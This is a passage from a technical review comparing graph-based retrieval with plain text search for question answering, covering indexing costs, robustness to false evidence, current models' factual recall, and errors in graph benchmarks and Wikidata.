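Han and colleagues took 135 seconds to index the MultiHop-RAG documents for text retrieval and 5,560 seconds, or about an hour and a half, to index them for GraphRAG. Searching the GraphRAG index was slightly faster than searching text. The system that retrieves triples took over two hours to build its graph, and searching that graph took eight times as long as searching text.

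On LongBench-v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, HippoRAG2 used 221 million tokens in total and text retrieval used 33 million. Nearly all of text retrieval's tokens went through an embedding model, which is much cheaper to run than the language model that builds a graph. HippoRAG2 scored 40.3% on questions about several documents, compared with 35.1% for text retrieval, but it did worse than text retrieval on questions about single documents.

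Reusing a graph index for many questions doesn't always make up for the computation it requires. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, HippoRAG2 used ten times as many language-model tokens for retrieval as for building the graph. It scored 52.5% overall, compared with 51.1% for text search.

Graph systems can also make prompts very long. In Xiang and colleagues' tables, prompts average 331,000 tokens for GraphRAG's global search and 101,000 for LightRAG, another graph system. The paper's text gives figures about a tenth as large, so one set is wrong, but even the smaller figures are more than ten times the roughly 900 tokens for plain text search.

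A graph also needs updating when its documents change. Wang and colleagues report that most systems rebuild the whole index after even a small change, and they cite a time of 281 minutes for GPT-4 to index one million tokens. Newer systems avoid some of this work. EraRAG fits new material into the existing groups and reduces update time by 95%, while LinearRAG skips extracting relations and reduces indexing time by over 77%.

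### Noisy, missing and false evidence

Real searches return irrelevant and false documents as well as useful ones. Amamou and colleagues tested this situation with RGB, a set of questions with documents already retrieved. For each question, they turned the documents into a small graph and compared the answers from the graph with those from the plain documents. They tried four prompts with the graph, including RGB's own prompt with minor changes.

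Some questions required combining several documents. Without irrelevant documents, GPT-3.5 answered 55% of these correctly from text and 84% from the graph with RGB's prompt. When 40% of the documents were irrelevant, the scores were 34% and 71%. These are large gains, but GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, had built the graphs. Written summaries from GPT-4o-mini might have helped GPT-3.5 as much.

GPT-4o-mini's results support this explanation. With RGB's prompt, it scored slightly lower with the graph than with text (80% against 82%), and the gap grew to seven points when 40% of the documents were irrelevant. Its graph scores were higher than its text scores only with other prompts, reaching 88% at best. Amamou and colleagues didn't try those prompts with plain text, so the improvement could come from the prompts' wording.

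When none of the documents contained the answer, the model was supposed to decline to answer. Graphs made it less likely to decline with three of the four prompts. The exception was the prompt that instructed the model to use only the documents, and even with that prompt, GPT-4o-mini declined only 43% of the time.

False documents reduced accuracy the most. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of one group of questions correctly from memory. Given documents with false answers, it still got 71% right when it read them as text. When it used the graph instead, it got only 11% right with the same prompt and 35% with the best prompt. Perhaps odd phrases or contradictions in the original text help the model notice that something is wrong, and extraction removes them. With the best prompt, the model flagged an error every time but still often failed to give the right answer.

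### When a graph is worth building

The case for a graph is strongest when the data are already stored as one. To decide who controls MyBank, a model has to add up the shares held by AlphaCorp and the companies it controls. If a text search misses the filings of Alpha2Corp and Beta Corp Spa, AlphaCorp seems to own only 40% of MyBank and not to control it. A query to an ownership register can follow every link, and no links are lost by extracting them from text. The register also gives each company its own identifier, which distinguishes BetaCorp from Beta Corp Spa.

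A graph built from text has fewer of these advantages. The model that extracts the entities has to determine whether two similar names refer to the same company, and an error can affect every later question. A person can check a path of triples link by link only if each triple points back to its source passage, whereas a system that fetches passages can cite them directly.

Text search is the better starting point for most collections of documents. It keeps qualifications, dates and unusual details that don't fit into a triple, and adding a document only requires computing its embeddings. A graph that helps select passages, as in HippoRAG2, keeps the original wording and can still connect distant documents. Whether those connections are worth the extra processing depends on how many questions need them.

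### How much a model must already know

A chain of searches also depends on the model's prior knowledge. Blum, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study this dependence mathematically in *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*. They represent true facts as links in a graph of n entities, and the model starts with some of these links. A question names two entities, and the model has to find a chain of true links between them. Each search takes one entity and returns one of its true links at random.

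The number of searches depends on whether the known links join up. Suppose they are scattered at random, with an average of c per entity. If c is below 1, they form many small, separate clusters. If c is above 1, one giant cluster appears, and the share of entities in it, γ, satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

With c = 1.5, the giant cluster contains 58% of the entities, and with c = 3 it contains 94%.

A giant cluster makes the problem easy. The model searches from the first entity until it finds a link into the cluster, does the same from the second, then connects the two through links it already knows. If the share of true links that lead into the cluster is at least a for every entity, this takes at most 2/a searches on average. Blum and colleagues prove that a is almost certainly at least γ/3 once c is large enough. Since γ is then close to 1, about six searches are enough on average, regardless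 of the graph's size.

When c is below 1, the number of searches grows at least as fast as √n. For a graph with Wikidata's 120 million entities, √n is about 11,000. The chain itself may have only a few links, but the model has to explore many wrong directions to find them. (The two proofs leave a gap for values of c just above 1.)

A model that knows many facts may still need many searches to find a crucial missing one. Suppose a model knows every employee of two large companies, but doesn't know that an employee of one is married to an employee of the other, which is the only connection between the companies. The model can't tell which employee to ask about, so the number of searches grows in proportion to the number of employees.

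The model may also generate false links from memory. If each link in a generated chain is correct with probability r, finding and confirming a correct chain of h links takes about h/r^h checks. For three links, that is about 4 checks if r is 90% and 24 if r is 50%.

Real search is usually better than a random link because a query such as "what inspired West Side Story" names the relation as well as the entity. Blum and colleagues list this difference among their limitations. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many searches a chatbot needs, but it explains why a model that knows more should need fewer. The proof would also hold if the known links came from a graph built in advance, which suggests that such a graph should help most where the model's own knowledge is patchy.

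### Current models, with and without search

Current models recall many more facts than the ones in these comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, with 79% accuracy. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Earlier in 2026, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded was 57%, on an easier version of the test.

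Scores have also risen on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 questions drawn from SimpleQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% without searching and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). A later compilation on Hugging Face lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.3%.

Some low scores come more from models declining to answer than from gaps in their knowledge. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of these questions, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that guesses are not penalized, and the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

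FACTS has separate tests for memory and for web search. The search questions often need several steps, such as finding three Olympic boxers and adding up their birth years. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these scores, in percent:

| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

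The two tests use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the effect of searching. Still, the models' scores are much closer together when they can search.

For short questions about single facts, a graph now has little to add to a good search tool. On the original SimpleQA, LLM Stats lists 97.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which leaves almost no room for improvement. That score almost certainly relied on web search, since Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* lists only 28.0% for the closely related V3.2-Thinking. The best result from Wu and colleagues' searched graphs was 43.3%, with GPT-4o.

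Graphs have more room to help with questions that combine several facts. *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on GTSQA, a set of such questions built from Wikidata. In this system, GPT-5 turns the question into a formal query. A version of ULTRA, the graph network that did poorly in PEEK, then runs the query and estimates how likely each entity is to be an answer, even when some links are missing from the graph. GPT-5 makes the final choice from the 50 most likely entities.

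The table shows how often at least one of GPT-5's answers was correct.

| What GPT-5 had | Correct |
|---|---|
| No graph | 46.4% |
| All of Wikidata | 72.9% |
| All of Wikidata, with the question's entities already identified | 86.7% |
| A small graph certain to contain the answer | 92.7% |

A strong model can therefore still gain 27 points from a graph. Identifying the right entities in advance adds another 14 points, so finding them is again a major obstacle. However, the questions favour the graph because their answers come from Wikidata, and Georgiev and colleagues did not test GPT-5 with web search.

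Han and colleagues came closest to comparing graphs with repeated searching, in an experiment where the model alternated between reasoning and retrieving. This helped both text and graph retrieval. Text stayed ahead on Natural Questions, and graph methods usually stayed ahead on MultiHop-RAG, though GraphRAG's local search did badly on unanswerable questions. But the answering model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is far weaker than a current search agent, and it searched a fixed set of documents instead of the web. A more useful test would give GPT-5 the GTSQA questions and a web search tool, with the same budget per question as the graph system, which was about 1.7 cents in model fees in Georgiev and colleagues' experiments on Wikidata.

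## What correct answers on graph benchmarks show

Even on GTSQA, a question set built from Wikidata, GPT-5 answered 46% of the questions correctly without a graph. A correct answer from a system that uses a graph may therefore have come from the model's memory. Scores can also mislead because the graph contains only part of the evidence, or because the reference answers are wrong.

### Answering from memory

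*Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with and without a graph on three question sets that use Wikidata. With the graph, the model uses Think-on-Graph, which explores the graph one link at a time. Ordinary web users asked the questions in WikiWebQuestions, and experts wrote those in QALD10-en. The table gives Hit@1, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer matches any reference answer.

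| Question set | No graph | Think-on-Graph |
|---|---|---|
| WikiWebQuestions | 68.10 | 72.75 |
| QALD10-en | 18.78 | 32.18 |
| GTSQA | 16.46 | 42.36 |

Think-on-Graph scores much higher on WikiWebQuestions than on GTSQA, but the graph adds 26 points on GTSQA and less than five on WikiWebQuestions. The wording of the prompt matters more than the graph on WikiWebQuestions. Without a graph, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68.10% to 58.42% when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

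Hit@1 may understate the graph's benefit, because a model can score a hit by naming just one of several right answers. On WikiWebQuestions, F1 (word overlap with the full list of answers) rose from 40.31% without a graph to 58.55% with Think-on-Graph. The graph probably helped the model give more of the right answers, though F1 also falls when a model adds unnecessary words.

These comparisons show how much the graph raised the total, but not which answers came from it. One of the researchers' examples asks for the airline that flies the Embraer 195, a passenger jet, and has its base at the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. Four triples together support the answer:

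- (Margaret Kenyatta, father, Jomo Kenyatta)
- (Jomo Kenyatta International Airport, named after, Jomo Kenyatta)
- (Kenya Airways, airline hub, Jomo Kenyatta International Airport)
- (Kenya Airways, item operated, Embraer 195)

Three systems correctly answered "Kenya Airways". Think-on-Graph found only the first of the four triples, then moved on to Mount Kenya and the Brazilian city where Embraer has its headquarters. Plan-on-Graph, a similar method, found only the link between the airline and the jet. FoG, the system that Sun and colleagues trained, found all four triples in nine queries. The other two presumably filled the gaps from memory, so a person could not have checked their answers by tracing them through the graph.

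Sun and colleagues call an answer supported only if the retrieved triples are enough to derive it. They also measure evidence coverage, a form of graph recall defined as the share of supporting triples a system retrieves. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph each covered 25% of the evidence in this example.

The same problem shows up in the overall scores. On GTSQA, Plan-on-Graph answered 39.33% of the questions correctly, but its retrieved triples contained the right answer for only 35.70%. At least one in eleven of its correct answers must therefore have come from outside the graph. The true share could be much higher, since the model may also have already known many of the answers it retrieved.

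### Rewarding a system for finding evidence

Developers usually train such systems with a reward based only on the final answer. A system that guesses "Kenya Airways" then gets the same reward as one that finds all four triples. FoG adds a reward for each supporting triple, so developers must know in advance which triples support the answer to each training question.

Working this out for existing questions is laborious, so a language model, Kimi-K2, wrote new questions around known triples. It might start by asking which airline has its hub at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport. It then replaces the airport's name with "the airport named after Jomo Kenyatta", and "Jomo Kenyatta" with "Margaret Kenyatta's father". Each replacement makes the question one link longer and adds a triple to the list of evidence. A program checks that the answer still follows and discards questions with unnecessary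 clues. This process produced 6,588 questions from 20,000 starting entities.

During training, query number t earns the reward

r_t = |(T_t ∩ S) \ (T_1 ∪ … ∪ T_(t−1))| / |S|

S is the set of supporting triples and T_t is the set of triples that the query returns. The top of the fraction counts the supporting triples that no earlier query had found. In the Kenya Airways example, each of the four triples earns 0.25 the first time and nothing after that. A correct answer earns another 0.7, and retrieving the answer from the graph earns 0.3. A system that finds only the link between Kenya Airways and the jet can therefore earn 1.25, while one that finds all the evidence earns 2. (Both can also earn up to 0.5 for making valid queries.)

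The table shows how different rewards affected a small model, Qwen3-4B. Each pair of figures gives Hit@1 and evidence coverage, in percent.

| Training | WikiWebQuestions | GTSQA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked examples | 70.10 / 70.63 | 46.19 / 49.85 |
| Adding rewards without evidence coverage | 74.35 / 72.91 | 46.97 / 51.43 |
| Adding a language model's score for the reasoning | 75.41 / 74.12 | 48.25 / 53.36 |
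| Adding the evidence reward instead | 76.93 / 78.34 | 50.52 / 58.64 |

The last three versions started from the same model and used the same questions, so the differences in their results are probably due to the rewards. The evidence reward raised coverage by 5.4 points on WikiWebQuestions and 7.2 on GTSQA. It also raised accuracy by 2.6 and 3.6 points, which suggests that looking for the full chain of evidence helps a system find the right answer. Using a language model's rating of the reasoning as a reward was less useful, perhaps because reasoning can sound convincing without the necessary triples.

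The system earned a reward only the first time it retrieved a supporting triple. When the researchers also rewarded repeats, the share of its queries on GTSQA that fetched a supporting triple it already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%, and coverage fell from 58.64% to 52.21%.

High coverage doesn't prove that the model used what it retrieved. FoG found the right answer in the graph for 65.34% of the GTSQA questions but answered only 50.52% correctly. Low coverage isn't conclusive either, because a question can have more than one valid chain of evidence.

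### Changing the graph but not the question

A more direct test is to change the graph and see whether the answer changes. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, did this with 4,028 multiple-choice questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, which pairs each question with a formal query. They ran the queries on Wikidata to get the current answers and the triples those answers came from. They made five versions of the graph for each question.

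One example asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Paris. The options include the euro, the French franc and "insufficient information".

| Version of the graph | What it contains | Answer that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Links from Paris to France and from France to the euro | Euro |
| Broken | The same graph without a link that the answer depends on | Insufficient information |
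| Similar entities | The intact graph, plus the franc as France's former currency | Euro |
| Well-connected entities | The intact graph, plus places such as Berlin and Europe with many links | Euro |
| Swapped | The franc in place of the euro | French franc |

All five versions have the same question and options, so a difference in the answers can't come from one question being harder than another. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose the right option 57.17% of the time on average when given the whole graph and no other help.

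The researchers tried to improve this score with a small network trained on intact and broken graphs. The network rates how relevant each triple is to the question, and the language model receives these ratings as notes alongside the full graph. It also estimates c, the probability that the graph as a whole supports an answer. The system then follows this rule:

answer = "insufficient information" if c < τ; otherwise, the language model's choice

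The researchers set the threshold τ using 300 separate questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for three versions of the graph.

| Version of the graph | No help | Relevance ratings | Ratings and sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76 | 69.02 | 69.02 |
| Broken | 55.41 | 47.39 | 67.85 |
| Similar entities | 62.14 | 66.63 | 60.10 |

Relevance ratings improved accuracy when the graph supported an answer but reduced it by eight points when the supporting path was broken. If a question asks which currency is used in Paris and the graph lacks the link from France to the euro, the link from Paris to France is still relevant. A high rating for that link may encourage the model to answer, even though the remaining triples don't identify the currency.

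The sufficiency check raised accuracy on broken graphs to 67.85%, but it also made the system decline questions it could have answered. A graph that listed the franc as a former currency still had a complete path to the euro. But adding the check to the ratings lowered accuracy on such graphs from 66.63% to 60.10%, slightly below the accuracy with no help. Averaged over all five versions, the full system scored 62.78%, an improvement of 5.6 points.

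The improvement on broken graphs may come partly from a flaw in the test. About 99% of the broken graphs contain the phrase "Unknown entity", and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their network may have learned to detect it. In validation, the network always rated intact graphs above their broken versions, which could also happen if it had only learned to detect the phrase. Repeating the test without the phrase would show how much of the improvement remains.

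A system can also easily raise its accuracy on broken graphs by declining too often. One that always answered "insufficient information" would score 100% on them and zero on the other four versions. One retrieval method, modelled on a system called FAICO, outscored the sufficiency check on broken graphs, with 69.86%, but scored only 31.33% on intact ones.

### When following a false graph counts as success

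In the swapped version, the graph gives France's currency as the franc, and a model that answers "euro" is marked wrong because the test is meant to measure whether the model uses the graph. Answering "franc" suggests that the model followed the graph, and answering "euro" suggests that it relied on memory, though it could also have guessed. Pham and colleagues therefore don't describe the overall score as factual accuracy.

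Systems often failed to follow swapped graphs. With RAPTOR, which groups and summarises similar text, accuracy was 62.16% on intact graphs and 40.47% on swapped ones. Relevance ratings raised accuracy on swapped graphs by 7.55 points when the model received the full graph.

Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on why the graph and the model disagree. A model that remembers Kazakhstan's capital as Nur-Sultan should follow an updated graph that has Astana, but it should not follow a false triple that someone has put in the graph. Amamou and colleagues counted resistance to false evidence as success, but it would count as failure on GRACE. A system that is easily misled by bad data could therefore score high on swapped graphs.

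The model can't determine from a bare triple which situation it is in. It would also need the triple's source and the date it was last checked. A better test could supply both, and reward the model for following a recent official record and for discounting an anonymous edit that contradicts several other sources.

GRACE also shows a problem with deciding whether to retrieve before looking at the graph. Pham and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict from the question alone whether the model could answer without retrieval. One skipped retrieval for about 12% of the questions and raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. The other skipped it for 68%, which lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points and accuracy on swapped graphs by 9.7 points. A classifier that uses only the question makes the same decision for all five graphs, so it can't detect when a graph contradicts the model's memory.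 Using PEEK to leave out facts that a model can already recall would carry the same risk, because some of those facts may have changed since the model's training.

### Errors in the reference answers

Most benchmarks compare a model's answer with a stored reference answer, and the reference can be wrong. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked over 1,000 questions from 16 graph question sets by hand. They randomly sampled 100 questions from WebQSP, 300 from ComplexWebQuestions and 60 from most of the other sets. Two people experienced with such questions reviewed each one independently and discussed any disagreements.

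In the samples checked, 52% of WebQSP answers and 49.33% of ComplexWebQuestions answers were judged correct, and the average across all the sets was 57%. Even allowing for sampling error of about ten percentage points either way for WebQSP and six for ComplexWebQuestions, both sets clearly have serious problems. The other sets had samples of only 60 questions each, too few to rank most of them.

The reviewers found several kinds of problem:

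- **Wrong answers.** For a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis, the reference answer is "2005".
- **Outdated answers.** WebQSP names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, though he left office in 2016.
- **Incomplete answers.** The reference for the animals supporting the British coat of arms gives the lion but not the unicorn.
- **Ambiguous questions.** One question asks what George Wilson does for a living, a name shared by a character in *The Great Gatsby* and several athletes.
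- **Questions with no factual answer.** WebQSP asks what to do in Atlanta with children.
- **Questions that are too easy.** The reviewers approved almost 99% of the answers in FreeBaseQA, but GPT-4o answered 90% of the questions without a graph.

Of the 48% of WebQSP answers outside the 52% figure, some are incomplete rather than false, and some belong to questions that nobody could answer definitively. The published rates don't show how common each problem is.

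This helps explain how systems can score more than 80% on WebQSP. Sun and colleagues list three results between 82.6% and 85.7%, all from systems developed on Freebase. If a reference list is incomplete, a system can still score a hit by naming one of the answers on it. A system that searches Freebase can also get credit for an outdated answer, because the reference came from the same graph, while a model that names Peru's current president gets none.

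Errors in the reference answers can therefore favour systems that use the graph the questions came from. Systems may also lose marks for correcting the graph, which could be one reason web search added so little to Wu and colleagues' scores on ComplexWebQuestions.

MetaQA, the set of film questions, is an extreme case. GRALAN and TransferNet scored 100% on its two-hop and three-hop questions, but Zhang and colleagues approved only 20% of the reference answers they sampled (25% elsewhere in their paper). For a question about the release dates of films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*, the reference answer omits his 2023 film. Both systems matched the benchmark's film graph, even where it was incomplete or out of date.

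The problem may affect GRACE too, because its questions come from LC-QuAD. Only 38% of the audit's sample from the two versions of LC-QuAD passed. Pham and colleagues replaced outdated answers by rerunning the queries, but this can't fix a question whose wording doesn't match its query. Such questions may be one reason Qwen scored only 63% even with the graph intact.

### Questions that a program can recheck

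Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, with 10,787 questions. They started from entities on Wikipedia's list of its most important topics and collected some of the Wikidata triples around each one. GPT-4.1 checked whether these triples could support a question requiring at least two links and, if not, chose entities to explore further. Once the triples were sufficient, it wrote a question, the answers, a minimal set of supporting triples and a formal query.

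A program then ran the query on Wikidata. If the results differed from the written answers, a smaller model could revise the query up to three times before the program discarded the question. This step removed about 30% of the 15,451 questions that GPT-4.1 had written. The researchers checked 300 of the remaining questions by hand and found 289 (96.3%) correct. Since every question has a query, developers can rerun the queries later to find answers that have changed.

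For these questions, a judge model accepted answers that meant the same as the reference. GPT-4o scored 54.2% without a graph and 59.9% with Think-on-Graph. It scored 45.3% without a graph when graded by exact match, so switching from exact match to the judge model raised its score more than adding the graph did.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o the supporting triples, its accuracy rose to 84.9%. Llama-2-7B, a much older and smaller model, went from 12.3% to 73.8%, well above the 57.0% that GPT-4.1 scored without a graph. The main difficulty in these experiments was finding the right triples, not reading them. The researchers supplied only the triples that justified the answer. Real retrieval would also return irrelevant ones, so its results would be harder to use even if it never missed a triple.

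A language model wrote the questions from a graph, so they may still favour graph methods over text search. The check also confirms only that an answer matches Wikidata, so if Wikidata is wrong, the query will return the same error every time.

### Missing, outdated and false triples

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found many such errors while using obscure Wikidata facts to test what language models know. Li compared candidate facts with Wikipedia and other web sources, and the share that passed varied greatly between relations.

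| Relation | Share that passed | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | A wrong year |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | The foundry that cast the bronze |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the original story |
| Headquarters | 25% | A former location |

These rates come from only about 120 checks in total, and Li chose little-known entities, so they are not estimates for Wikidata as a whole. They suggest that a graph can be very reliable for one relation and poor for another, especially when the facts change over time.

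A false triple was never true, while an outdated one used to be. For example, Wikidata falsely listed the foundry Susse Frères as the creator of *L'Homme qui marche I*, a sculpture by Alberto Giacometti. It also had an outdated triple that placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although the company moved to San Jose in 2019. That triple would still correctly answer a question about 2018. Wikidata's editors can attach start and end dates to a triple, but the dates help only if editors fill them in and the program reads them.

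A fact missing from a knowledge graph may still be true, so a benchmark that treats every answer outside its reference list as wrong can count correct answers as errors.

A model's answer can differ from the graph even when the graph has no error. Li also found ambiguous questions, such as one asking when "Putnam" was founded, which could refer to several places. Wikidata lists Cape Plaka in Crimea as part of Ukraine, but models may give a different answer because Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014. A cinema in Tangier has three founders, so a benchmark that accepts only one of them will mark correct answers wrong.

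Faulty facts can look like unusually difficult ones. Li sorted questions into seven levels of difficulty according to which models could answer them. When Li corrected the reference answers to a few questions in the hardest level, those questions all moved down two levels, because some models had already answered them correctly. PEEK's labels contain the same kind of error.

The effect of missing triples is clearest in PathQuestion, a set of two-hop and three-hop questions built from part of Freebase. Its creators released both a small graph for answering the questions and the larger graph they extracted it from. In *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and reference answers the same but replaced the small graph, which has 3,377 triples, with the larger one, which has 375,444.

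For 5,325 of the 7,105 questions, following the same relations in the larger graph led to answers missing from the reference list. Suppose a question asks for the profession of a king's child. If the small graph records one child and the larger graph records three, the professions of the other two also fit the question. A system that finds them gets no credit for them under the original list.

Accuracy fell substantially on the larger graph, both for language models used without further training and for systems trained to follow links. Counting the new answers as correct recovered only part of the loss. The larger graph also has more links at each step, so there are more chances to follow a wrong one. High scores on the small graph are therefore possible partly because someone had already removed most of the links that lead to wrong answers.

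Hernandez and colleagues also examined PathQuestion-Large, a companion set with a larger graph. In a third of its records, the entity named in the question is also one of the accepted answers. A system could get these questions right without following any links.

Missing and incorrect triples also require different safeguards. A sufficiency check can detect an incomplete path, and the system can then decline to answer or search elsewhere. The same check would accept an outdated or false triple if the path was complete. If someone asked FoG where Roku's headquarters were, it could retrieve the Los Gatos triple, achieve full evidence coverage and still be wrong. A date on the triple might show that it was old, but detecting a triple that was never true usually requires a second source.
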